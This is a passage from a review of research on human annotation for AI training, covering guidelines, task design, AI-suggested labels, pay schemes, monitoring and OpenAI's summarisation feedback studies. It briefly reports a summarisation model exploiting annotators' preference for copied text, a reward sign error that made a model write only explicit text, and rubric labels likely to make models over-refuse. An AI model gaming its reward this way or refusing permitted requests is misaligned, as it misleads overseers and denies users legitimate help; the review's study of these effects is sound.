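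Annotators can agree on a label while applying different guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two annotators read 200 sentences from news articles and choose which of 12 guidelines applied to each. The annotators didn't know which guidelines marked a sentence as subjective and which as objective, and the researchers worked out the labels afterwards. The two annotators' choices led to the same label for 151 sentences, but they had chosen different guidelines for 66 of those. Another pair, who labelled the sentences in the usual way, reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for hard cases. With only two people in each condition, the study can't show how common this is. Recording the guidelines took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling.

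### Checking features and judging violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining the answers to separate checks, like those in a rubric, gives the same verdict as asking people for one directly. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for forum comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy, 20 online workers per condition judged each of 2,000 photographs or comments.

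In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present without seeing the policy, and the researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the three. In the verdict condition, people read the policy, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual labels "descriptive", but they don't mean personal opinions, as Röttger and colleagues do.)

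People were more lenient when they gave a verdict. On average, the share who found a violation was lower than in the factual condition by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and by up to 8 points for clothing and comments. The formula may explain some of the gap, because someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will report at least one of the three on about 14% of harmless items. People in the verdict condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, but they reported features after giving their verdict, and someone who has just said that a meal is allowed has little reason to add that it is high in sugar.

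Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the difference arose because people in the factual condition lacked context, since an outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. They ran a third condition that added a description of the setting to the factual questions, and the difference from the verdicts remained.

The effect varied a lot between the four types of item. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 38% of meals, and for 63% of the meals that people had disagreed about in the factual condition. The figure for forum comments, the type most similar to a chatbot response, was only 3.5%. The researchers' test can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the evidence for an effect on comments is the average difference, not the results for individual comments.

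Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. In all four settings, classifiers trained on the factual labels predicted more violations than people found. The loss of accuracy was at least as large as the loss from familiar problems such as noisy labels or a smaller dataset.

The same thing could happen with a safety rubric. Suppose a developer asks annotators whether a response names a dangerous chemical, describes a weapon or mentions an illegal act, and rejects the response if any answer is yes. A model trained on these labels would probably refuse more requests than the same annotators would want. A rubric with weighted criteria might err in the other direction, but Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test one.

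### The same definitions on different screens

Annotators' answers can change even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to five versions of a labelling task, all with the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet and up to 50 tweets per person.

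| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

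The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The researchers suspect it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although the instructions allowed both, or seeing the labels side by side may have led them to pick the one that fitted best. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and regretted not including a version of the single screen with the options reversed. When annotators went through all their tweets for one label and then again for the other, they applied each label less often if it came second. Fatigue could explain this, but the researchers didn't test for it.

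Majority labels for individual tweets also differed between versions, especially for hate speech, where chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. It is hard to say how much of this came from the screens, because each majority label came from three people, and two new groups using an identical screen would also have disagreed on many tweets. The percentages in the table are better evidence because each is based on about 9,000 labels.

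The effects on trained models were smaller. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. On test labels from all five versions combined, the models were right 77% to 80% of the time about offensive language and 68% to 70% of the time about hate speech, with equal weight given to tweets with and without the label. The model trained on single-screen labels predicted offensive language noticeably differently from the other four, so that screen's design did affect the model. But models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. If each version had given annotators a distinct concept of hate speech, its model would probably have done best on that version's labels.

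### Rating responses and comparing them

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) relabelled 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset of real chatbot feedback, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item contained a conversation and two possible responses. In one conversation, the user keeps asking how to steal a car. One response suggests using Uber or Lyft instead, and the other repeats that stealing is illegal.

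Thirty-three computer science graduate students judged the items in two formats. In the rating format, they scored one response at a time from 1 to 5. In the comparison format, they saw both responses and either chose one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. Each student did both tasks on the same 40 items, at different times and in a different order, and two students judged each item. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" without defining it, to allow for different interpretations. A student could prefer the first response in the car thief example for being helpful or the second for being firm.

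Agreement hardly depended on the format. When two students compared responses directly, they gave the same answer (A, B or neither) 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When the researchers inferred preferences from separate ratings, agreement was 54% and kappa was 0.38. Developers usually collect comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable than ratings, but this experiment provided no evidence that they are.

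Dsouza and Kovatchev then asked whether the same items divided people in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a measure where identical sets would score 1 and unrelated sets of this size a little over 0.1. The researchers concluded that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that the difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

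That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With only two students per item, one careless score can make an item look ambiguous. The same two students might have produced a quite different set of ambiguous items if they had repeated the task, but nobody did, so there is no figure to compare the 0.25 with.

Comparing each student's own answers across formats is more informative. A student's ratings implied the same answer as her direct comparison 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, she had a preference in one format and none in the other, and in 12% she reversed her preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev think this suggests that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. But the kappa for one student across two formats was 0.50, higher than for two students using the same format, so changing the person affected the preferences more than changing the format did. The researchers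 describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within one, but this is true only after they remove the ambiguous items. Students differed most on those items, so removing them is bound to raise agreement between students.

Pooling the labels from both formats didn't help either. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 with the comparisons alone and 0.45 with all four labels per item.

Finally, the researchers replaced the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They took each model's preference to be the response with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the response is to the model as a continuation of the conversation. Most pairs of models agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, compared with 0.43 for the students' comparisons. The models' agreement was high partly because most pairs consisted of a model and a further-trained version of it. The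 models' preferences matched the students' only moderately, and the items on which models disagreed were almost unrelated to those on which students disagreed. These models are far weaker than the AI judges of 2026, and the match with human labels improved with size. Still, a developer who judged these annotators by agreement alone would have picked the models over the students whose preferences the models were supposed to predict.

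### Precise wording and worked examples

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) compared vague and precise instructions for the same task. Workers saw a sentence from a film review, labeled positive or negative, and marked the words that supported the label. Researchers use such markings to evaluate methods of explaining a model's decisions.

Under four vague versions of the instructions, workers had to mark words or parts that "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Under a precise version, they had to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the sentiment. Two more versions added four worked examples to one of the vague instructions. One set of examples had only the essential words marked, and the other had whole phrases marked.

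Workers with vague instructions marked between 29% and 38% of the words. Those with the precise instruction marked 21% and agreed with each other more than any other group did. Workers who saw examples with marked phrases marked 45% of the words, up from 32% with the same instruction and no examples. Examples with only essential words marked were meant to encourage brevity, but workers who saw them marked 36%. Neither set of examples increased agreement. Examples can therefore shift a whole group's labels in one direction without making them more alike, and a developer who looked only at agreement would miss the change.

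Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with commonsense questions. Workers with the precise instruction again marked the fewest words, but most of the findings about agreement did not recur. Agreement was already high, perhaps because the questions were shorter and people agree more about common sense than about films. Precise wording may help most where people would otherwise interpret the task differently.

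The choice of instructions also affected which explanation method scored best on the film reviews. Against markings made with the precise instruction, Integrated Gradient scored 0.47 and the simpler Gradient method scored 0.42. Against markings made after annotators saw the phrase examples, Integrated Gradient scored 0.34 and Gradient scored 0.41.

Examples may have a stronger influence when annotators write text themselves, such as model answers for training. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar et al., 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that the examples in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns, which crowdworkers then reproduced in the items they wrote. Because the study analysed existing datasets, it provides weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would.

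### Annotators who see an AI's answer first

Some projects ask annotators to review labels suggested by an AI model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how independent such reviews are, using a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York with any of 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

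Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't noticeably weaken the effect. Annotators weren't faster with suggestions, but they were more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues also ran a version with suggestions from Llama, another model, and those annotators moved towards Llama's labels instead of GPT-4's. With 20 options, labels are easy to overlook, and the suggestions may have helped people notice them. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two models often disagreed with each other. Against unassisted labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. Each model scored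 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the assisted labels to test the model that suggested them would greatly overestimate its performance.

The change also affected what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators given GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

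*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Its 18 volunteers divided videos into scenes and marked any crimes or accidents, with suggested segments for half of the videos. Suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23% and increased agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers argue that the suggestions didn't distort judgment, because assisted and unassisted annotators were equally close to the consensus. But half of the annotators behind each video's consensus had seen the suggestions, so any distortion would have shifted the consensus too. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing assisted labels with a consensus of unassisted annotators.

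### Differences from commercial feedback work

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different guidelines for comparing chatbot responses. Röttger and colleagues and Kern and colleagues used tweets from the same hate speech collection, and Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the format of the task but not the definition of quality. Detailed guidelines would probably increase agreement on chatbot responses too, but a rise as large as 0.20 to 0.78 may be unusual. Annotators who label a tweet as hateful or not apply one concept, while those who compare two long answers may have to weigh accuracy, tone, length and safety. Guidelines can define each of these clearly without settling how much each one counts.

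The tasks were also short. Annotators spent an average of 35 minutes on Schroeder and colleagues' task and about an hour on Gutiérrez and colleagues' videos. Someone who works on a commercial project for weeks has time to memorise the guidelines, but also to drift from them. Ruggeri and colleagues' annotators said they began to drift within 200 sentences.

Money also played little part. Kern and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage, and the students' grades in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment didn't depend on whether they agreed. Chiang and Lee did reject work, but their stated rule only required workers to mark at least one word. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about annotators who can lose pay for following their own judgment.

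## Experiments that vary pay and monitoring

In the best-known test on online workers, Shaw, Horton and Chen's *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (2011), a penalty for disagreeing with the majority made answers more accurate, although the theory of agreement pay predicts that it should make the data worse. In the study, 2,159 people looked at a website and answered questions about it, five of which counted towards a score. A control group got no special incentive, and everyone else saw one of fourteen schemes. Several of these tied money to being right or to matching the majority. Others used only messages, such as a notice that someone would review the answers or a personal appeal with a photograph.

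The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers out of five. The penalty for disagreeing with the majority added 0.46, and a prompt describing the Bayesian truth serum added 0.47. Each raised average accuracy from about 42% to about 51%. No other scheme had a significant effect in the main comparison. A reward for agreement added 0.34, a penalty for wrong answers added 0.20, and the notice of review lowered the score by 0.05.

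Threatening to reduce pay for wrong answers seems to have improved accuracy less than threatening to reduce it for answers that differed from other workers'. Shaw and colleagues think the successful schemes worked because they combined money with a reason to think about how other people would answer, which may have made workers read the website more objectively. They also suggest that workers feared being banned from the platform, which can happen when their work is repeatedly rejected. But a penalty for wrong answers ought to cause the same fear, and it improved accuracy less than half as much. Perhaps workers doubted that an employer who needed the answers could tell which ones were wrong, but expected it to see which ones differed from the majority.

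The experiment provides little evidence about whether penalties work better than rewards. The two agreement schemes differ by only 0.12 of a question, and the fact that one result was significant and the other wasn't doesn't establish a difference between them. In a smaller experiment by Harris in 2011, by contrast, bonuses improved accuracy most. Workers in that experiment rated how well job applications fitted a job description, and gained or lost money according to whether a recruitment expert agreed.

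Horton and Shaw's slides, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, give results from the Shaw experiment for one question and 1,233 workers. About 78% of workers with a financial incentive answered correctly, compared with 65% of the control group. In a tournament for status, 80% answered correctly, so money may not have been essential to improving accuracy.

On another of the five questions, workers did worse than chance. The most popular answer was probably wrong, and a penalty for disagreement would fall on workers who answered correctly. The gain of 0.46 is a total over all five questions, so it could include a loss on this one. A developer without an answer key could not detect such a loss.

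Shaw and colleagues ultimately paid everyone the maximum, so they measured how people respond when they first read a description of a payment rule. An annotator on a long project, by contrast, learns which answers actually cost her money. More importantly for feedback data, the study measured accuracy on questions that all had correct answers, so the scores would not have shown whether the penalty also made people give up sincere minority opinions.

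### Safe answers and shared cues

The game in which a player types "bird" for a woodcock is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish designed to get people to label pictures without pay (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, 2004). Neither player can see the other's words. The first word they both type becomes a label for the picture, and every match scores the same number of points. Each pair has two and a half minutes to label 15 pictures. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played, producing more than 50 million labels.

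Many of those labels added very little. For *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic wrote a program that played without analysing the picture. It guessed the next word from the labels earlier players had agreed on, which are off limits to later pairs. The program matched its human partner on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. Players' habits made their labels easy to guess. For example, 81% of pictures with the label "guy" also had the label "man", and more than a tenth of the off-limits words were colours. Google's version of the game gave more points for descriptive labels, but Weber and colleagues thought the difference was too small.

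*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) explains why players behave this way. In its model, a player chooses whether to think only of common words or search her whole vocabulary, and then what order to type her words in. When every match scores the same and speed matters, she does best to think of common words and type the most common first, even if her partner has searched his whole vocabulary. Scoring rare words more highly can reverse both choices if players care enough about the extra points to stop hurrying.

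The ESP data come from one set of rules, with no comparison group that typed labels without having to match, so the time limit may explain some of the generic labels. Most of the labels were still accurate. Labeling a woodcock "bird", for example, would have counted as correct on an accuracy test like the one Shaw and colleagues used. Rewarding matches can therefore improve accuracy on a fixed set of questions while discouraging people from reporting anything their partners might have missed.

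Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose?*, compared paying workers for matching other workers' answers with paying them for accuracy. Workers saw a photograph taken inside a building and marked on a floor plan where the camera had been. One group read that their pay depended on how close their answers were to the true location, and the other that it depended on how close their answers were to those of most other workers. The researchers excluded workers who had marked places outside the building or given almost the same answer every time, which left groups of 41 and 43.

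The group paid for matching was more accurate overall, and its answers lay closer together. Rao and colleagues suggest that pay for matching may have discouraged people who intended to click at random, or may have made workers think harder about which spot others would choose. Their significance test treats the five photographs as its units, so it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that this group happened to have a few more good map readers, who would have raised its accuracy on every photograph.

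The photographs shared between zero and four landmarks with the floor plan. The one that shared none showed an exit sign pointing to where a person should turn to find the exit. Many workers mistook the sign for the exit itself and marked the wrong place, and more did so when they were paid for matching other workers' answers. One worker reported going by "the long corridor and what looks to be an exit at the end". Rao and colleagues infer that workers relied on a cue they expected others to notice, and warn that paying for matching could lower overall accuracy in some situations.

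In preference data, length or a confident tone could play the part of the exit sign.

### Paying more for unexpected answers

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of matching without rewarding people for giving the expected answer. They asked workers to count the cameras, camcorders, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. Some workers first read a false hint that such pictures contained 60 devices on average, some read a true hint of 34, and others read no hint. The table shows how far each group's average count was from the correct number.

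| Pay | No hint | False hint (60) | True hint (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Matching bonus, larger for unexpected answers | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Truth-serum wording | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

The fourth rule, which Faltings and colleagues call the Peer Truth Serum, paid one cent for a match close to the hinted number and six cents for a match anywhere else. Suppose a worker who hasn't yet counted thinks 60% of the others will answer close to the hint and 10% close to some other number. She expects 0.6 cents from either answer, so copying the hint has no advantage. If she then counts 34 devices, she will think others are more likely to have found about 34 too, and she can expect more from reporting her own count. Under the ordinary matching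 rule, with its bonus of four cents, she would expect 2.4 cents for copying the hint and only 0.4 for the other number.

With the false hint, this rule cut the error from 5.63 to 0.80, a significant improvement on flat pay. Its advantage over ordinary matching just missed the usual threshold for significance. The bonus for a "reasonable count", which left workers to guess what the employer considered reasonable, did worst of the simple schemes. With the true hint, it was significantly worse than paying no bonus.

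Some of the variation in the table has little to do with the bonus. Faltings and colleagues ran the treatments in batches at different times and didn't assign workers to them at random. When they reran the flat-pay version at one cent instead of five, the error with the false hint fell from 5.63 to 2.84. Lower pay is unlikely to improve counting, so much of that drop may reflect who happened to be online. The outcome is also the error of the workers' average count, so individual errors can cancel out. If half the workers counted 24 and the other half 44, the average would be the correct 34 and the error would be zero.

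Another drawback of the rule for annotation is that the employer must know the likely bias in advance. The researchers knew it here because they had created it, but they suggest estimating it from the answers to a batch of similar tasks. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) developed a more general version of the rule in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, and report that an experiment confirmed its theoretical properties.

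The truth serum was one of the two best schemes when Shaw and colleagues asked workers questions about a website, but by far the worst when Faltings and colleagues used the same wording for a counting task. The survey after the counting task suggests that workers were confused. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. Workers who don't understand the payment rule can't respond to it in the way Prelec's proof requires. In the Shaw experiment, the prompt may have worked just because it reminded people that others were answering too.

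A 2012 survey of psychologists by John and others comes closest, of all this work, to studying unpopular answers. They asked the psychologists anonymously whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, and offered some of them truth-serum incentives. Those offered the incentives admitted to more than the control group did. Nobody could check the admissions, but people seldom invent misconduct, so the extra ones were probably honest.

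### Workers who learn to give the same answer

Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but there are other equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they saw. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested which equilibrium people choose. In each round of a trick-or-treating game on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the software picked one of two houses. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and then reported which kind it was. The payment depended on the player's report and the reports of others.

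Gao and colleagues first had groups of three play 20 rounds. Each player would earn an average of $0.91 a round if everyone always told the truth, or $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end, players in about 46% of the games had settled on claiming M&M's every time, while honesty prevailed in at most 5%.

The researchers then made it equally profitable for everyone to claim M&M's or everyone to claim gummy bears, hoping that players who couldn't talk would fail to coordinate. But in 36% of the games, all the players ended up claiming gummy bears. About 55% of the sweets were gummy bears, and players wrote afterwards that they had noticed this and agreed on the likelier claim.

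Two more versions, with groups of four, removed the reward for unanimity. In one, everyone earned $0.15 a round for giving the same answer and an average of $0.50 for honesty. Players stopped giving the same answer, but no game in either version settled on honesty. When Gao and colleagues paid people playing alone a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

Unlike the other players, those on flat pay couldn't see anyone else's reports, so it is unclear how much of their honesty came from the pay and how much from having nobody to coordinate with. The instructions also stressed that any claim was acceptable, and players learned which sweet they had without any effort. Faltings and colleagues object that ordinary online work is nothing like this. Gao and colleagues limit their warning to cases where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. Comparing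 two long chatbot responses honestly takes work, so flat pay may not work as well for that task.

In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) studied whether people in a laboratory would gather information before taking a risk. Competitive rewards could be associated with more information gathering, but this depended critically on participants knowing nothing about their peers' strategies and results. A bonus rule tested on isolated annotators may therefore have different effects once they can see a leaderboard or each other's labels.

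### How much to pay, and for what

Paying more gets more work done, but not necessarily better work. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put traffic-camera pictures in order. Better-paid workers completed more sets but were no more accurate. They also said afterwards that the job was worth more, and workers at every pay level thought they deserved somewhat more than they had received. Mason and Watts concluded that workers had used the offered rate to judge what the task was worth. In a second experiment, which used word puzzles, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

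*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) extends the finding to bonuses. The size of a performance bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A developer who cuts rates halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels than one who pays the lower rate from the start.

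*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses improved quality on tasks where extra effort produces better work, such as proofreading, if the bonus was large enough for workers to care about. The exact standard workers had to reach to earn it mattered much less. Bonuses didn't improve quality on tasks where trying harder made no difference. By this logic, a bonus might help an annotator catch a false claim that she could look up, but it wouldn't help her judge a proof if she lacked the mathematics, or decide which of two reasonable styles is better.

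Ho and colleagues also found that even workers without a bonus believed that an employer might reject poor work, so flat pay on Mechanical Turk still carries some incentive for quality. This may help explain why the review notice in the Shaw experiment made no difference, since most workers probably assumed that someone would check their answers anyway. It also makes the control groups in all these experiments a poor guide to what annotators would do if their pay were secure.

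### Monitoring and reviewers with known views

Research on conventional jobs gives little evidence that monitoring workers improves their performance. Ravid and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring pooled 94 samples with about 23,000 people. It found an average correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, and 0.11 between monitoring and stress. Another 2022 meta-analysis, by Siegel and colleagues, found nearly the same figures and also linked monitoring to slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more misconduct. The near-zero average for performance may combine jobs where monitoring helped with jobs where it did harm. Neither analysis covered people who judge chatbot responses or measured whether monitored workers changed their opinions.

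Psychologists have measured that directly in experiments on accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's views to someone. In 1983 Philip Tetlock asked students to write down their thoughts on subjects such as affirmative action and capital punishment. Some expected to explain themselves to a liberal, some to a conservative, some to a person whose views they didn't know, and some to nobody. Students who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views toward the listener's. Those who didn't know the listener's views considered more sides of the question, apparently to prepare for objections from either side.

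Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this literature in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they make up their minds, because afterwards they mostly defend what they have already said. They should not know the audience's opinion, because if they do, the easiest course is to agree with it. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reached a judgment than with what they decided.

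Review of annotators' labels seldom meets these conditions. Annotators learn the developer's view from the guidelines and a little more about the reviewer's view from every rejection. The resulting conformity suits a prescriptive project, but it is a problem in a descriptive one, and telling annotators which of their labels a reviewer overturned makes it worse. A reviewer who checked annotators' reasons without revealing a preferred answer would come closer to the kind of accountability Lerner and Tetlock recommend. No experiment seems to have tried this on annotators, and results from students who discussed capital punishment once may not apply to contractors who compare responses all week for a living.

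### The missing experiment on preference data

No experiment published by October 2026 appears to vary penalties or agreement pay in preference annotation and then measure whether minority views disappear. Some recent work comes close. Liu, Cai and colleagues used gold questions, but designed them to detect carelessness rather than the loss of minority views. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, rewarding a model's answers for how well they and other models' answers predict one another. It reports that the method favours honest and informative answers over deceptive ones. This may not hold for paid people, since many players in *Trick or Treat* abandoned the truth.

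The missing experiment would need to measure how often annotators in two differently paid groups choose the less popular response, and also test why the rates differ. Suppose a penalty for disagreement reduced the minority's share from 30% to 25%. Annotators might be hiding their opinions, or they might have stopped clicking at random, since random clicks also inflate a minority. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could later ask the same people for their own preferences on the same pairs, anonymously and for flat pay. Annotators who had hidden their opinions would tend to switch to the minority response, while those who had only become more careful would tend to stay with the majority.

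Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,250 independent judgments in each group, and more if each annotator judges many pairs. At Lambert's lower figure of a dollar per preference, the first round would cost about $2,500.

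## What developers have disclosed about their annotation rules

Experiments can isolate causes, but few resemble the work that developers pay for. Developers describe that work in their own papers, including the instructions, the selection of annotators and the agreement rates. The most detailed accounts date from 2019 to 2022 and are out of date, because models and data collection methods have changed since.

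### Annotators who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's first attempt to train a language model to summarise using human feedback. Annotators hired through the data vendor Scale AI read a news article or Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. OpenAI also supplied about 100 example comparisons labelled by its researchers.

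After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the model's.

Ziegler and colleagues judged as accurate 26 of 30 post summaries from the model that copied, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. They had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. This explains why the model copied, but not why annotators preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suggest that some annotators used copying as a sign of accuracy because it was easy to check and let them work fast.

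Two researchers picked the same summary of a Reddit post 61% of the time, two annotators 46%, and a researcher and an annotator 38%. Random choice would give 25%. Annotators may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold. But the gap between 46% and 38% could be due to chance, and when choosing the happiest continuation of a story, annotators agreed more with researchers (44%) than with each other (38%). These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text apparently mislabels the annotators' agreement with each other as their agreement with the researchers.

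Scale's quality checks might not have caught the shortcut of favouring copied text if many annotators shared it. Scale had a few trusted annotators label a large set of items, kept those on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into everyone's work as gold questions. It removed freelancers who did badly on the gold questions, and only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own. If the trusted annotators also favoured copied text, the answers to the gold questions would have had the same bias.

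An accident in the same project shows how thoroughly a model can learn a single guideline. For the story task, OpenAI had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, and by the time they noticed, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

### Teaching annotators the researchers' standard

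OpenAI's next summarisation project aimed to close the gap between researchers and annotators, and its annotation was openly prescriptive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) defines a good summary as one that is good "according to our judgments", and explains that the researchers hired annotators because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves.

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and then wrote the instructions. New annotators went through paid training, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers. Before reading the original post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might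 have missed if they had read the post first. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show people where they differed. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours or on video calls. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, but dismissed the lowest performers.

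The written instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Those near the top counted for more, but there was no fixed rule for weighing one against another, and annotators were expected to learn how through practice and feedback. Because they learned much of the standard from corrections, the guidelines alone would not have been enough to reproduce the labels.

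On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures are much higher than in 2019, but chance agreement had also risen, from 25% to 50%, because annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four. With a kappa-style correction for chance, agreement between researchers and annotators on Reddit posts rose from about 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement between researchers hardly changed, from about 0.48 to 0.46. The task was apparently about as debatable as before, but annotators' judgments had moved much closer to the researchers'. This correction is rough, partly because Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which someone was indifferent.

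Annotators agreed with researchers four points more often than researchers agreed with each other. The difference is within the margin of error, but it could also arise if annotators learned to give the researchers' usual answer. Suppose that in every pair of summaries, 84% of researchers prefer the same one. Two researchers chosen at random will then agree 73% of the time, but an annotator who always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen researcher 84% of the time. The labels of an annotator trained this way show what researchers typically prefer and leave out their individual differences.

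The summaries also improved. Annotators preferred those from the larger model trained on feedback to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. On Reddit posts, Ziegler's annotators had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly. On news articles, annotators still preferred the first three sentences, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The earlier annotators may have been partly right about news, where the opening sentences often contain the main points.

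Better annotation accounts for only part of the improvement over OpenAI's 2019 results. The larger model had 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in 2019, and was trained on human-written summaries before it received any feedback. OpenAI also filtered the Reddit posts, limited the length of the summaries and collected labels in large batches instead of continuously.

OpenAI found that excluding annotators who agreed less with others did not improve the reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. When researchers discussed the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have helped some of them notice errors they had missed, or persuaded them to accept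 a colleague's taste, and the agreement rate is consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI's later paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that a second annotator often gave detailed comments on a task, and the first then had a chance to respond. A reviewer who has to defend a correction may find that the first annotator was right, which can't happen if the reviewer just overwrites the label.

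### Screening annotators or trusting their judgment

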